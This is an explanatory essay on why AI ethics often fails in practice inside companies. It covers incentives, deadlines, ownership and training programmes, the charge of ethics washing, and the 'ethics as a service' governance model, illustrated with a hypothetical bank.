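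### Why people who care still don't act

Ignorance is only part of the explanation. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes an interview study in which engineers knew and cared about the risks but said that raising concerns harmed them professionally. The study describes the result as "compliance theatre", in which organisations signal a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. The researcher concludes that training individuals harder won't solve the problem.

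**Incentives** can make a sensible precaution a bad choice for the manager who has to order it. Suppose a two-week fairness test would delay the launch of the bank's lending system and cost €100,000 in lost business. Skipping the test leaves a 5 percent chance of a fault that would cost the bank €4 million, an expected loss of €200,000. If the test would reliably catch the fault, the bank should run it. But a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date would certainly lose the bonus by ordering the test, and may have left before anyone discovers the fault. The bank could pay part of the bonus a year after launch, and only if the system still meets its acceptance criteria.

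**Deadlines** have a similar effect lower in the company. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, ethics specialists had to work to product teams' schedules, which left time only for superficial checks. This is often worse at start-ups, which worry about survival and rarely have specialists. A company can protect time for the test by making it a condition of launch, like a security review, so nobody has to argue for it each time.

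**Ownership** is often unclear as well. Practitioners report that nobody knows who has to update a document after the model changes. When a company builds on another's model, it can't see how the supplier trained it, and the supplier may not see how customers use it. If the bank's chatbot gives men and women different advice, the bank has the conversations that reveal the problem, but perhaps only the supplier can correct the model. The bank should settle in the contract who investigates and how quickly.

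**Translation between roles** fails in both directions. Engineers often lack training in explaining an audit to managers, while lawyers and designers struggle to turn a policy into instructions for engineers. At the bank, a compliance officer might write "no unjustified disparities", and an engineer might reply that the system wrongly refuses 20 percent of qualified applicants in one group and 26 percent in another. Neither can tell whether the system passes until they write an acceptance criterion together.

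Some researchers have worked with future users to design tools for such conversations. One group developed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance experts, who found it practical and well matched to the EU's AI Act. CORDIS's *Practical ethics for the AI age* describes another tool from the EU-funded project AIOLIA that guides ethics and technical experts through a semi-structured discussion of a system's design. These tools provide a shared document, but they can't give the compliance officer authority over the launch date.

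### Which skills developers lack

AIOLIA also led to a training programme. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, designed it partly in response to a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris, in which practitioners had particular difficulty translating ethical requirements into design measures. They wanted to learn by doing, on realistic cases and with concrete tools. The programme teaches four skills:

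1. Identify what in a project raises an ethical concern.
2. Work out which ethical requirements the concern involves, and why.
3. Choose technical or organisational measures and decide which come first.
4. Recognise when measures conflict, and justify the compromise.

Participants practise on invented cases. In one, a driverless taxi stops at a hospital entrance and blocks an ambulance. In another, it drives away from an airport with a passenger's medication locked in the boot, and the company records the suitcase as a "lost item". Small groups identify the problems and choose no more than eight measures from a long list. Without the limit, participants tend to choose dozens, which no real team could carry out.

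Many participants in the pilot sessions could spot a problem but not say which requirement it fell under, and they found conflicts between requirements even harder. Technical experts sometimes focused on one technical fault and overlooked everything else. People reviewing others' projects struggled to judge which measures were feasible. Lawyers tended to notice privacy and discrimination issues first, while engineers tended to notice robustness and safety issues, which is a reason to train them together.

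Eleven sessions reached 432 people, but only 15 of them attended the one for AI researchers and engineers. Most of the others were students, ethics reviewers or policymakers. Prégent and Grinbaum relied on informal feedback and didn't measure what anyone learned, so we don't know whether the training improves people's designs. None of the four skills involves testing whether a measure works for users. A group might propose a better warning for when the taxi's boot fails to open, but wouldn't check whether a hurried passenger notices it. The bank could add a fifth exercise in which participants test one of their measures on a few people from another department.

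### Is it public relations?

Critics suspect that much of this activity serves a company's image. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the charge that companies adopt prominent but soft policies to avoid binding rules. This is one form of "ethics washing", or pretending to be more ethical than one is. The paper also points to gaps in developers' training and to the lack of effect that McNamara and colleagues found.

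Studies of practitioners give the charge some support. According to Deng and colleagues, two studies describe organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and a third describes companies that follow ethical practices only where these suit the business. Practitioners fear that arguments about profit and reputation lead to superficial work. These arguments are often the easiest way to get a budget, but they stop working when the ethical choice costs money.

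The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that US employers responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures. Courts came to treat the procedures as evidence that an employer was obeying the law, even where its practices hadn't changed. AI companies could similarly adopt committees, model cards and review forms that protect them in court without changing their products.

There is also evidence that rules, including expected ones, change how companies work. Privacy, the value with the longest-established legal rules, came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. European practitioners often trace their knowledge of privacy to the GDPR. Practitioners in Germany report formal requirements for explaining models, which stem partly from regulation. In several studies, companies wrote policies and assigned staff because they expected a law to take effect.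 The EU's postponement of most duties for high-risk systems may therefore weaken a motive that was already prompting companies to act.

A company's motive also doesn't determine what its ethics work achieves. If the bank documents its data only to look responsible, an auditor can still use the document to discover that self-employed customers are missing from the data, and a court may order the bank to hand the document over.

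But most of the evidence for progress concerns roles, policies and documents, which companies would also produce if they were complying only on paper. To tell the difference, one has to look at decisions. The bank could publish how many proposed systems its ethics review changed, delayed or stopped in a year. If the review affected none out of 30, it may be for show, or teams may have fixed the problems beforehand because they knew the review was coming. An outsider could tell which by comparing a few early proposals with what the bank launched.

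### Ethics as a service

A company that can't be trusted to judge itself could hire someone else to do it, or share the work with them, as Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) argue for in *Ethics as a Service*. Their model comes from cloud computing, where a customer can rent finished software, rent only the machines and do everything else itself, or rent a platform and build its own programs on it.

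| Task | Company does everything | Outsider does everything | Ethics as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the ethical code | Company | Outsider | Independent board, in discussion with affected people |
| Set the procedure and supply tools | Company | Outsider | Independent board |
| Decide what the code means for a product | Company | Little room to adapt | Company's own developers, who publish their reasons |
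| Audit | Company | Outsider | Independent board, covering the whole company's conduct |

A company that does everything itself can choose a definition of fairness that its product already meets. An outsider often arrives after launch, may lack access to data and trade secrets, and can lead employees to think that ethics is someone else's job. Under the shared model, the bank's developers would still have to decide what fairness means for loans, but the board could reject a definition chosen for convenience.

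Morley and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal leaves the hardest questions open: who picks the board's members, whether the company should pay them, and who decides to stop a harmful project. A board that designs the procedure and then audits it has a reason to find that the procedure works. When Morley and colleagues wrote, the British innovation agency Digital Catapult was running a partial pilot with start-ups that combined an ethics framework, consultations and an independent board. The pilot had no results yet.

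In later research, Deng and colleagues report that review boards for algorithms remain rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to daily development. They also point out that evaluators are not truly independent when the company pays them and sets their terms.

A shared board seems most useful for small companies, which can't afford their own specialists. Several small lenders could fund one through their trade association, so that no single lender could dismiss it over an unwelcome finding. A large bank can pay for its own experts and needs outside advice less, but it does need someone who can refuse a launch and whose salary doesn't depend on the launch going ahead.
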